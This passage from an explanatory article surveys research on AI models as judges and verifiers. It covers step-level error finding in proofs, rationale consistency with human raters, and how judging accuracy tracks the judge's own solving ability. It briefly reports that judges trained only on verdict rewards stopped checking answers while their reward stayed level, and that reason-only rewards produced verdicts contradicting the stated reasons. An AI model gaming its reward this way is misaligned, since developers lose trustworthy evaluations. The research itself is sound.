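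balanced accuracy = (a + b)/2

balanced F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

Solving these two equations for a and b gives the rates in the table. Both results come from the same step labels, so the gap between the third and fourth columns is the share of flawed solutions that the judge rejected while misidentifying the first wrong step.

| Judge | Accepts a flawless solution | Rejects a flawed solution | Rejects it and finds the first wrong step | Rejections with the wrong first step |
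|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% | 59% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look almost equally good at catching flawed proofs when only their verdicts are compared, but GPT-5 is much better at locating the errors. Some of the location mistakes may be harmless, because careful readers can disagree about whether a gap is in step 4 or step 5, and a judge can describe the right error but give the wrong step number.

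Weaker judges mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B marked the step as correct, but the human annotators caught the mistake. Success on easier problems also didn't carry over to these. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a scalar process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error here.

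More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 on step checking from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B had almost no effect. This fits the earlier finding that voting can't correct a mistake that a judge usually makes.

More recent models still have this problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores judges on model-written proofs in advanced mathematics, first by verdict alone and then by whether another model finds that the explanation and location of the error also match expert notes. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but rejected only 55.1% with a matching explanation, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked the right reason. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected 35.0% with a matching explanation. It also accepted 96.4%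 of the valid proofs, compared with 78.9% for GPT-5.5, so its rejections are more likely to come with a usable explanation.

A judge that finds one real error may miss others. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore also measures coverage, the share of proofs or papers in which the judge finds every known error. Its method rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The method's coverage was no better than the baseline's on the Hard2Verify benchmark, but it was higher on ArxivMathGradingBench.

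The evidence for research mathematics is still limited. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an agent on 21 proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. The agent accepts a step only after working out a justification for it. It failed to confirm only three of the valid proofs. The difficult cases were flawed proofs that presented false mathematics in a rigorous form, on subjects where the model's knowledge was weak.

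### Comparing reasons with human reasons

Outside mathematics, there is often no single error to find. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a judge's reasons with those of human raters. Its 1,000 pairs of answers come from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and are split equally among code, science and technology, general conversation, and multilingual tasks. For each pair, GPT-5 split the raters' explanations into three to seven specific reasons and dropped vague ones.

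The judge lists its five main reasons, and another model scores how well each matches a human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can belong to only one match, so one broad remark can't earn credit several times. If S is the highest total score that any such matching gives and n is the number of human reasons, then

rationale consistency = average of S/n over all pairs

In one example, the task was to write short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that people preferred. o3 matched three of the four reasons people gave, including that the other answer was too long and left out the game's name, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini matched none. It counted the preferred answer's claim to meet the limit as a strength without checking the length.

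Over the whole set, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. It stood out in this way in all four areas, including code. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. These scores don't mean that most of the models' reasons were false, because a valid reason earns nothing if the human raters didn't mention it, and a model that gives five reasons can't match all of the raters' reasons if they gave seven.

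Wang and colleagues then trained judges by GRPO in two ways. One version earned a reward only for the right verdict. The other earned

R = V × (1/n) Σ P(k), summed over the positions k of the judge's matching reasons

where V is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match human ones. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge gives three. If its first and third reasons match, the reward for a right verdict is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, it is 0.58, so the judge does better by putting the important reasons first. V is necessary because judges rewarded only for their reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

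Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell below 0.1% with the combined reward. These results concern general preferences. The table shows how the same two kinds of training affected verdicts on mathematics and code.

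| Test | 14B, verdict only | 14B, verdict and reasons | 30B, verdict only | 30B, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 92.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| RM-Bench, code | 77.8% | 82.2% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.6% | 91.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| JudgeBench, code | 85.7% | 90.5% | 76.2% | 95.2% |

Rewarding the reasons improved all four code results, but it improved mathematics only for the smaller judge. The largest gain, 19 points, amounts to only eight of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. The RM-Bench code results cover more pairs and show gains of 3 to 4 points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in the human reasons, which the verdict-only judges never received.

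During training, the two kinds of judge received almost the same reward for their verdicts. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would not have noticed one of them stop checking the answers.

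## How closely does judging follow the ability to solve?

Developers often pick the best available problem solver as their judge. Two different claims could justify this. One is that models that solve more problems also judge more accurately on average. The other is that a given judge is more accurate on the problems it can solve than on the rest. To keep these apart, suppose that a judge can solve a share s of the problems, and that its verdict is right on a share a of those and a share u of the others. Then

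accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Judges with a higher s should be more accurate if the claim about models is true, and each judge's a should be higher than its u if the claim about problems is true. The claim about models could hold even if the claim about problems did not, because strong solvers might judge well only because they are better at most tasks. On the counting problem, a judge that can work out 47 should reject 53, but only if it does the calculation while judging and uses the result.

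### Solver and judge scores on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues had four models answer JudgeBench's questions themselves, and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges.

| Model | All, solving | All, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 60.71% | 66.07% | 88.10% | 64.29% |
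| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 67.86% | 69.64% | 66.67% | 50.00% |
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 58.93% | 75.00% | 73.81% | 59.52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 37.50% | 64.29% | 64.29% | 26.19% |

(The paper gives Llama's mathematics score as 63.27% and its score on reasoning puzzles as 67.86%. It must have swapped the two, because 63.27% is 62 of the 98 puzzles and 67.86% is 38 of the 56 mathematics questions.)

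Overall, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and three of them have nearly equal scores in both roles. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the overall scores combine opposite results in mathematics, where every model scored 2 to 27 points higher as a judge than as a solver, and in coding, where every model scored 14 to 38 points lower. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in code. The two rankings also differ in mathematics, where GPT-4o was the best judge but the third-best solver.

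Guessing helps a judge more than a solver, so equal scores in the two roles don't mean equal skill. A judge that flips coins scores 25% under order-swapped scoring, while a solver can rarely guess the answer to a competition problem. If a model correctly judged every question it could solve and flipped coins on the rest, it would score s + (1 − s)/4, where s is the share of questions it can solve. That is 66% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude. All four models scored 8 to 11 points below this level overall, and 21 to 47 points below it in coding. So even where their judging and solving scores match, the models must have misjudged some questions they could solve.

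### Comparisons across more models

Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but larger studies find the same tendency. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, with 64 attempts at each problem. The same models then judged one another's solutions without the answer key. Their balanced accuracy as judges, which would be 50% for guessing, rose almost linearly with their own success rate at solving. On medium-difficulty problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers had much less of an advantage.

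*When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that better solvers gave more accurate verdicts, this time among 21 models on nine sets of problems. However, more accurate verdicts did not always make a judge more useful. The researchers measured usefulness as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a policy answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Better solvers brought larger gains than weaker solvers when they judged answers from other model families, but not when they judged their own, because they accepted more of their own mistakes.

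The researchers suspect that strong reasoning models gain less from judging their own solutions because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### When the weaker model is right

In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a judge sees two solutions to a mathematics problem and decides whether both are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right. Guessing at random scores 25%.

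The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice questions that test quantitative reasoning. Eight models wrote the solutions and also judged them. Each judge saw every pairing of the models in both orders. There were 36 pairings, including each model paired with itself. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | GSM8K, all pairs | GSM8K, one right | AQUA-RAT, all pairs | AQUA-RAT, one right | MATH, all pairs | MATH, one right |
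|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.2% | 76.9% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 62.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4% | 64.1% | 69.3% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.0% | 52.3% | 68.5% | 44.4% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.3% | 27.8% | 61.0% | 24.1% | 50.4% | 22.6% |

The best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right, and did worst when both were wrong. A judge can therefore score well on easy problems just by marking most solutions as right. Gemma 2 2B got 64% on GSM8K overall but was close to chance on the pairs with only one right solution.

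Qwen 2.5 72B solved the most problems, but Qwen 2.5 14B, a much smaller model from the same family, beat it as a judge in every column.

Stephan and colleagues then tried to predict a judge's accuracy on each pairing from solving scores alone, with the linear formula

judge's accuracy ≈ β₀ + β₁S_J + β₂S_A + β₃S_B

Here S_J, S_A and S_B are the shares of a dataset's problems that the judge and the two solvers answer correctly, and the β values are weights fitted to the data. For the four largest judges, the formula explained between 85% and 93% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.85 to 0.93).

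The regression can't establish that judging depends on solving, though the result looks like strong evidence for it. Stephan and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each judge, so S_J has only three values, one per dataset, and mostly indicates which dataset is easier. S_A and S_B can predict accuracy simply because two good solvers often produce pairs in which both solutions are right, and judges do best on those pairs.

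In a more informative test, Stephan and colleagues took only the pairs with one right solution and compared the judges' accuracy with the difference in overall solving score between the model that was right and the model that was wrong. The two were closely related, with a squared correlation above 0.78. When the stronger solver was right, accuracy sometimes approached 100%. When the weaker solver was right, accuracy was often below 20%, worse than guessing among the four verdicts.

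Stephan and colleagues infer that judges are biased towards better models, perhaps because better models write more convincingly. But stronger models may also make different kinds of mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the same set of problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. And when a weak model solves a problem that a strong one fails, something in the problem may mislead strong models in general, including the judge.

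To test the role of writing style in a judge's verdicts, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict those verdicts using only surface features of the two solutions. Some classifiers used word frequencies, and others used sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of the verdicts correctly.

This fits the idea that judges respond to style, but it doesn't prove it. Style can reveal which model wrote a solution, and therefore how likely it is to be right, so style would partly predict the verdicts of even a perfect judge. A classifier could also beat 25% by always predicting the judge's most common verdict.

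The same study suggests that a judge's own answer to a problem can be at least as useful as its verdict on other models' answers. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between two models' answers, the chosen answers were right only 0.3 percentage points more often, on average, than those of the better model alone. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the improvement was 0.9 points. The study compared this method with having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote among the three answers. On average, choosing was no more accurate than the vote for any of the four largest judges.

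### The same judge on solved and unsolved problems

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested whether a given model judges better on the problems it can solve, which these comparisons between models do not show. They had GPT-4 and GPT-5 each solve 800 problems from two ProcessBench datasets and, separately, look for the first wrong step in a given solution to each problem. On the MATH problems it had solved, GPT-5 correctly identified the first wrong step or the absence of one 70.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% on those it had not solved. Across both models and both datasets, the difference was 34 to 46 percentage points.

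These differences probably exaggerate the effect of solving on judging. Both models accepted 73% to 97% of the flawless solutions but identified the faulty step in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones, so nearly all their correct judgments were approvals of flawless solutions. The judge is more likely to solve easy problems, which are also more likely to come with a flawless solution.

The numbers may also contain technical errors. ProcessBench numbers steps from zero, and in one example about tan 315°, GPT-4 described the error that the annotators had marked, a false claim about the signs of sine and cosine, but gave a step number one higher. GPT-5's reported solving rate on MATH, 30.5%, is implausibly low, so the study may have counted many solved problems as unsolved.

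In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain why a simple comparison of solved and unsolved questions can mislead. They had 11 judges mark answers from three weaker models as right or wrong. Every judge was too lenient. On average, the share of answers it marked right was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

A judge that approves almost everything will seem more accurate on questions it can solve, even if it checks nothing. Its verdict is right whenever the answer is right, and other models' answers are usually right on easy questions, which are also the ones the judge can solve.

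To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge can answer it, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer under review is right. Each variable is 0 otherwise. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

r(G, J given A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

If r(G, J) and r(G, A) are both 0.4 and r(J, A) is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.16/0.73 = 0.22, so controlling for A removes nearly half of the apparent link between solving and judging. The table shows the lowest and highest partial correlations among the 11 judges. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference.

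| Questions | Ordinary judging | With the judge's own answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam knowledge) | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| MT-Bench (writing) | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.93 |

In ordinary judging, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

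That conclusion seems too strong, because a small correlation between yes-or-no variables can correspond to a large difference in accuracy. If a judge can answer 70% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 80% of them, an ordinary correlation of 0.25 between the two would mean that its verdicts are right on 87% of the questions it can answer and 65% of the others. The GSM8K results are also uncertain, because the strongest judges solved nearly every problem, leaving few unsolved ones for comparison.

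Still, being able to answer a question often didn't help the judges as much as it should have. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when they judged wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves.

Giving judges their own answers raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. This ties the verdict more closely to the judge's own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions.

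### The solve-to-judge gap

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured directly how often judges fail on problems they can solve. They call this share the solve-to-judge gap:

gap = P(wrong verdict | right solution) = 1 − a

The gap is 50% for a judge that guesses between two answers. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models on pairs of right and wrong answers from three parts of PPE Correctness: MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model solved the problems, judged the pairs, and judged them again with the true answer in its prompt. The table shows six of the models, and all columns except the last refer to MATH.

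| Judge | Solves | Judges correctly | Judges correctly with the true answer | Gap | Average gap, all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 66.8% | 94.1% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.1% | 83.2% | 90.4% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 74.8% | 73.0% | 95.7% | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% | 6.9% | 16.0% |
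| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 98.2% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| RM-R1, 32B (from DeepSeek) | 87.5% | 94.3% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |

Averaged over the three parts, the gap ranges from 14% to 37% in the paper's detailed results and from 15% to 35% in its main chart. It is smaller in mathematics, especially for judges trained to reason at length. The best of these judges misjudged about 5% of the MATH problems and about 25% of the GPQA questions that they could solve.

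Sun and colleagues report that judging accuracy converges near 95% when the prompt includes the true answer. The 32B models did average 93% to 97% over the three parts, but the 7B models averaged only 83% to 92%. On MATH alone, every model reached at least 90%.

Sun and colleagues take this convergence as evidence that solving ability limits judging ability. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it is not the only limit. Seeing the true answer raised the model's judging accuracy on MATH by 27 points, but the model could already solve 66% of the problems, and without the true answer it misjudged a third of those. If the true answer brought its accuracy to 94% on solved and unsolved problems alike, about two-thirds of the improvement came from problems it could already solve. Its accuracy without the true answer was also no lower on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, at about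 68% by the formula at the start of this section.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows how a judge can fail on a problem it can solve. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the answer is 10. A wrong solution also gets the y-coordinate 2 but halves the original x-coordinate instead of doubling it, which gives the point (2, 2) and the answer 4.

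Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem correctly on its own. As a judge, it praised the wrong solution for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates" and claimed that the point (8, 2) did not follow from the steps. Its prompt was for a comparison and a short explanation, not a solution, and it did not work out the answer while judging.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when they switch from solving to judging. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once may fail when it tries again while judging.

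### Rewarding the judge's own solution

In S2J, short for Solve-to-Judge, the judge solves the problem before it compares the two answers, as in RM-R1, but its own solution also counts towards the reward. The judge earns 0.5 if its solution is right and 0.5 if its verdict is right:

R = R_solve + R_judge

A judge that gets 47 on the counting problem and prefers the solution ending in 47 earns 1. It earns 0.5 if it gets 47 but prefers the solution ending in 53, or if it gets 53 but prefers the one ending in 47. Because the two rewards are added, the judge gets no bonus for a verdict that agrees with its own solution. It has to learn during training that a right solution makes a right verdict more likely.

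For mathematics and questions with known answers, a program checks the judge's solution. Tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so a scalar reward model scores the judge's own response and the two responses under review. The judge earns the solution reward if its response scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. If the scalar model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, the judge gets no solution reward for that pair, and its reward depends only on the verdict.

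Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with a variant of GRPO. The model's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 56.7% to 65.5%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. The average solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, a drop of 16.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. The paper reports the drop as a 16.2% reduction, and one table caption incorrectly calls that figure relative.

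Training on mathematics pairs alone reduced the gap to 20.9%. Adding the other data barely changed the gap but raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 62.8% to 65.5%, so the improvement did not come only from narrowing the gap.

S2J is not clearly the best 7B judge for mathematics. Its gap on MATH fell from 33.7% to 12.1%, but the gap was 9.8% for a 7B version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek reasoning model. That version also scored 64.7% on PPE Correctness, close to S2J, though it was trained on almost four times as many pairs. In RewardBench's reasoning category, S2J scored 87.5%, while RISE-Judge, another judge built from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 96.1%.

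The original model's prompt had no instruction to solve the problem first, so the improvement over that model may come partly from the new prompt. Sun and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two rewards, which gives a better idea of what each reward contributes.

| Reward during training | PPE Correctness | Average solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
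| Own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward raised accuracy by 3 points and cut the gap by 9.3 points. But the solution reward alone made the model a worse judge than it was before training. Solving the problem helps a judge, but the judge also has to learn to check the two answers against its own.

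## What happens on problems the judge cannot solve?

A judge that solves a problem itself and gets it wrong will favour any answer with the same mistake. In *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much worse judges do in this situation, using answers that people had marked by hand.

### Expert labels on 1,200 answers

Six models each answered 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of these for the study, and the other 40 are the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older question set. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% without a clear verdict.

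Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one right and one wrong answer in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Each judge was tested with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a correct reference written by a person.

The paper measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

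κ = 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. κ is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If the experts mark 80% of answers correct and a judge approves everything, the two agree 80% of the time, but p_e is also 80%, so κ is 0. For pairs without ties, p_e is about one half, so a κ of 0.86 means about 93% agreement and a κ of 0.16 means about 58%.

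The table shows pairwise κ, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, expert reference | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, own answer | Unsolved, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
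| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its κ was 0.86 on the questions it had solved and 0.16 on the others. Every judge benefited from its own answer, but only on questions it had solved. An expert reference raised GPT-4o's κ on the unsolved questions to 0.83. When judging single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert reference reached a κ of 0.63 over all questions, compared with 0.47 for the larger GPT-4o without one.

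A reference mainly needs to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, the five judges together reached 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human references edited to contain an error. Errors are also common in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references that come with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

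Two features of the study probably exaggerate these contrasts. First, the judges had also supplied answers, so some pairs on unsolved questions probably contained the judge's own wrong answer, alongside a reference with the same text. Second, the human graders were told to grade against the expert references, so a judge given the same references would agree with the graders more often for that reason alone.

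Finance also accounts for 960 of the 1,200 answers, and the paper doesn't split these κ values by subject. Some finance questions require calculation, such as finding the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease that began in April, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The payments average $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. Others need no arithmetic, such as a question in the published *No Free Labels* dataset on how a provision differs from a contingent liability.

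A reference answer helps a judge most when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a reference raised its balanced accuracy on 500 pairs from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where many texts are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was clear under only one of two scoring methods.

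### The judge as a hidden solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, a different team from the one behind RM-R1, offer a simple model of why judging fails on unsolved problems. A reference-free judge has no source of truth except its own ability to solve, so the model treats it as a solver that keeps its solution to itself. It makes three assumptions about a question with k possible answers:

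- The judge works out its own solution, which is right with probability c and doesn't depend on the answer under review.
- When the judge's solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- The judge accepts the answer under review if it matches its own solution, and rejects it otherwise.

The judge therefore accepts a right answer with probability c. To accept a wrong answer, it has to make a mistake, with probability 1 − c, and reach that same wrong answer, with probability 1/(k − 1). So it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

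These two rates determine the AUC, the probability that a right answer scores above a wrong one, with ties counted as half. If the judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the right answer wins outright with probability t(1 − f). The two tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Adding half the ties to the wins gives (1 + t − f)/2, and putting in the two rates gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

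With four possible answers, a judge that solves 25% of the problems has an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. A judge that solves 70% accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.8. In general, the judge beats chance only if c, the share of problems it solves, is greater than 1/k, the share a random guesser would solve with k possible answers. If answers are free text, k is very large and two solvers who make unrelated mistakes rarely give the same wrong answer, so the formula becomes (1 + c)/2 and the judge that solves 70% has an AUC of 0.85.

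The same formula covers a pairwise judge that picks the answer matching its own and guesses at random if neither does. On the counting problem, a judge that gets 47 picks the right solution, one that gets 53 picks the wrong one, and one that gets 49 guesses. On problems the judge fails to solve, c is 0, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.33 with four possible answers and nearly 0.5 with free text. As problems get harder, the judge fails more of them, and its overall accuracy falls toward chance.

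The model leaves out line-by-line checking, which can expose an error even if the judge never finds the answer. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and restrict the model to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric, outside evidence or an easy way to check the answer.

The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that the omission matters. Under the model, κ on unsolved questions should be zero or lower. Phi 4's −0.08 fits, but without a reference GPT-4o reached 0.30 and Llama 0.39. These two judges may have spotted errors directly or solved some of the questions while judging, since "unsolved" means only that one attempt had failed. When the judges had to compare responses against their own wrong answers, roughly as in the model, κ moved closer to zero for four of the five and did not change for Phi 4.

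### Shared errors

The assumption that mistakes are spread evenly is the least realistic of the three, because some wrong answers are more common than others. On the counting problem, 53 is a much more likely mistake than 52, because solvers who forget the overlap get 53.

Let s be the shared-error rate, meaning how often the judge's own solution matches the wrong answer it is judging. The judge then accepts wrong answers at rate s, and the formula becomes

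AUC = (1 + c − s)/2

The judge beats chance only if it is right more often than it shares the policy's mistake. With c = 0.4 and s = 0.5, its AUC is 0.45, which is worse than chance, even though it solves far more than the 25% that guessing among four answers would achieve. Solving more than the guessing rate is therefore not enough for useful verdicts, though it is necessary if the judge shares the policy's errors at least as often as it would if its own errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers.

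*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

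If a judge's mistakes match the policy's 60% of the time, then s = 0.6(1 − c), and the judge needs to solve more than 37.5% of four-option questions, rather than 25%, to beat chance. A judge that solves 40% would have an AUC of 0.52 instead of 0.60. The AUC of one that solves 70% would fall less, from 0.80 to 0.76.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues conclude that models may be converging. Part of the overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Either way, a stronger judge makes fewer errors but may share a larger fraction of them with a strong policy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models scored too high and stronger ones too low. This happened because the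 key rewarded mistakes that matched the judge's own and marked correct answers wrong wherever the judge had erred.

Some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. In four example pairs on science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A judge chosen for making different mistakes from the policy could therefore be more useful than its solving ability alone would suggest.

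### Why easy questions make a judge look better

A judge can get a high AUC without reading the answers, just by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose a policy solves the counting problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard competition problem in one of ten. If the judge scores every answer to the counting problem 1 and every answer to the competition problem 0, a randomly chosen right answer beats a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time, for an AUC of 0.90.

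Lin and colleagues used partial correlations to deal with a similar problem. Chen and colleagues work out its size within their model. If p is the policy's success rate on a question and c the judge's, the ordinary AUC exceeds the value for a judge of average ability by

½ · Cov(p, c) · [1/E(p) − 1/((k − 1)E(1 − p))]

The covariance is positive when the same questions are easy for both models, which is usually the case. For example, if answers are free text and both models solve one half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average c is 0.5. That should give an AUC of 0.75, but the ordinary AUC is 0.91.

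The within-question AUC corrects for this by comparing each right answer only with wrong answers to the same question. It averages the AUCs of the individual questions, weighting each by its number of right-wrong pairs. A judge whose scores depend only on the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so its within-question AUC is exactly 0.5. Pairwise tests such as JudgeBench already make this correction, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

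### Chance-level verdicts on research mathematics

Chen and colleagues tested the model on answers from Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while an automatic optimiser revised Haiku's written instructions. The judges scored the answers, but their scores did not affect the revisions. The main judge was Claude Sonnet, a larger model. To estimate c, Chen and colleagues also had each judge answer questions itself, and they counted any attempt that ran out of tokens as a failure. The predicted AUC in the table is an upper limit because the formula used to calculate it assumes no extra shared errors.

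| Questions | Judge | Possible answers | Judge solves | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | Free text | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions | Haiku | Free text | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 4 | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 (uncorrected) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 (uncorrected) |

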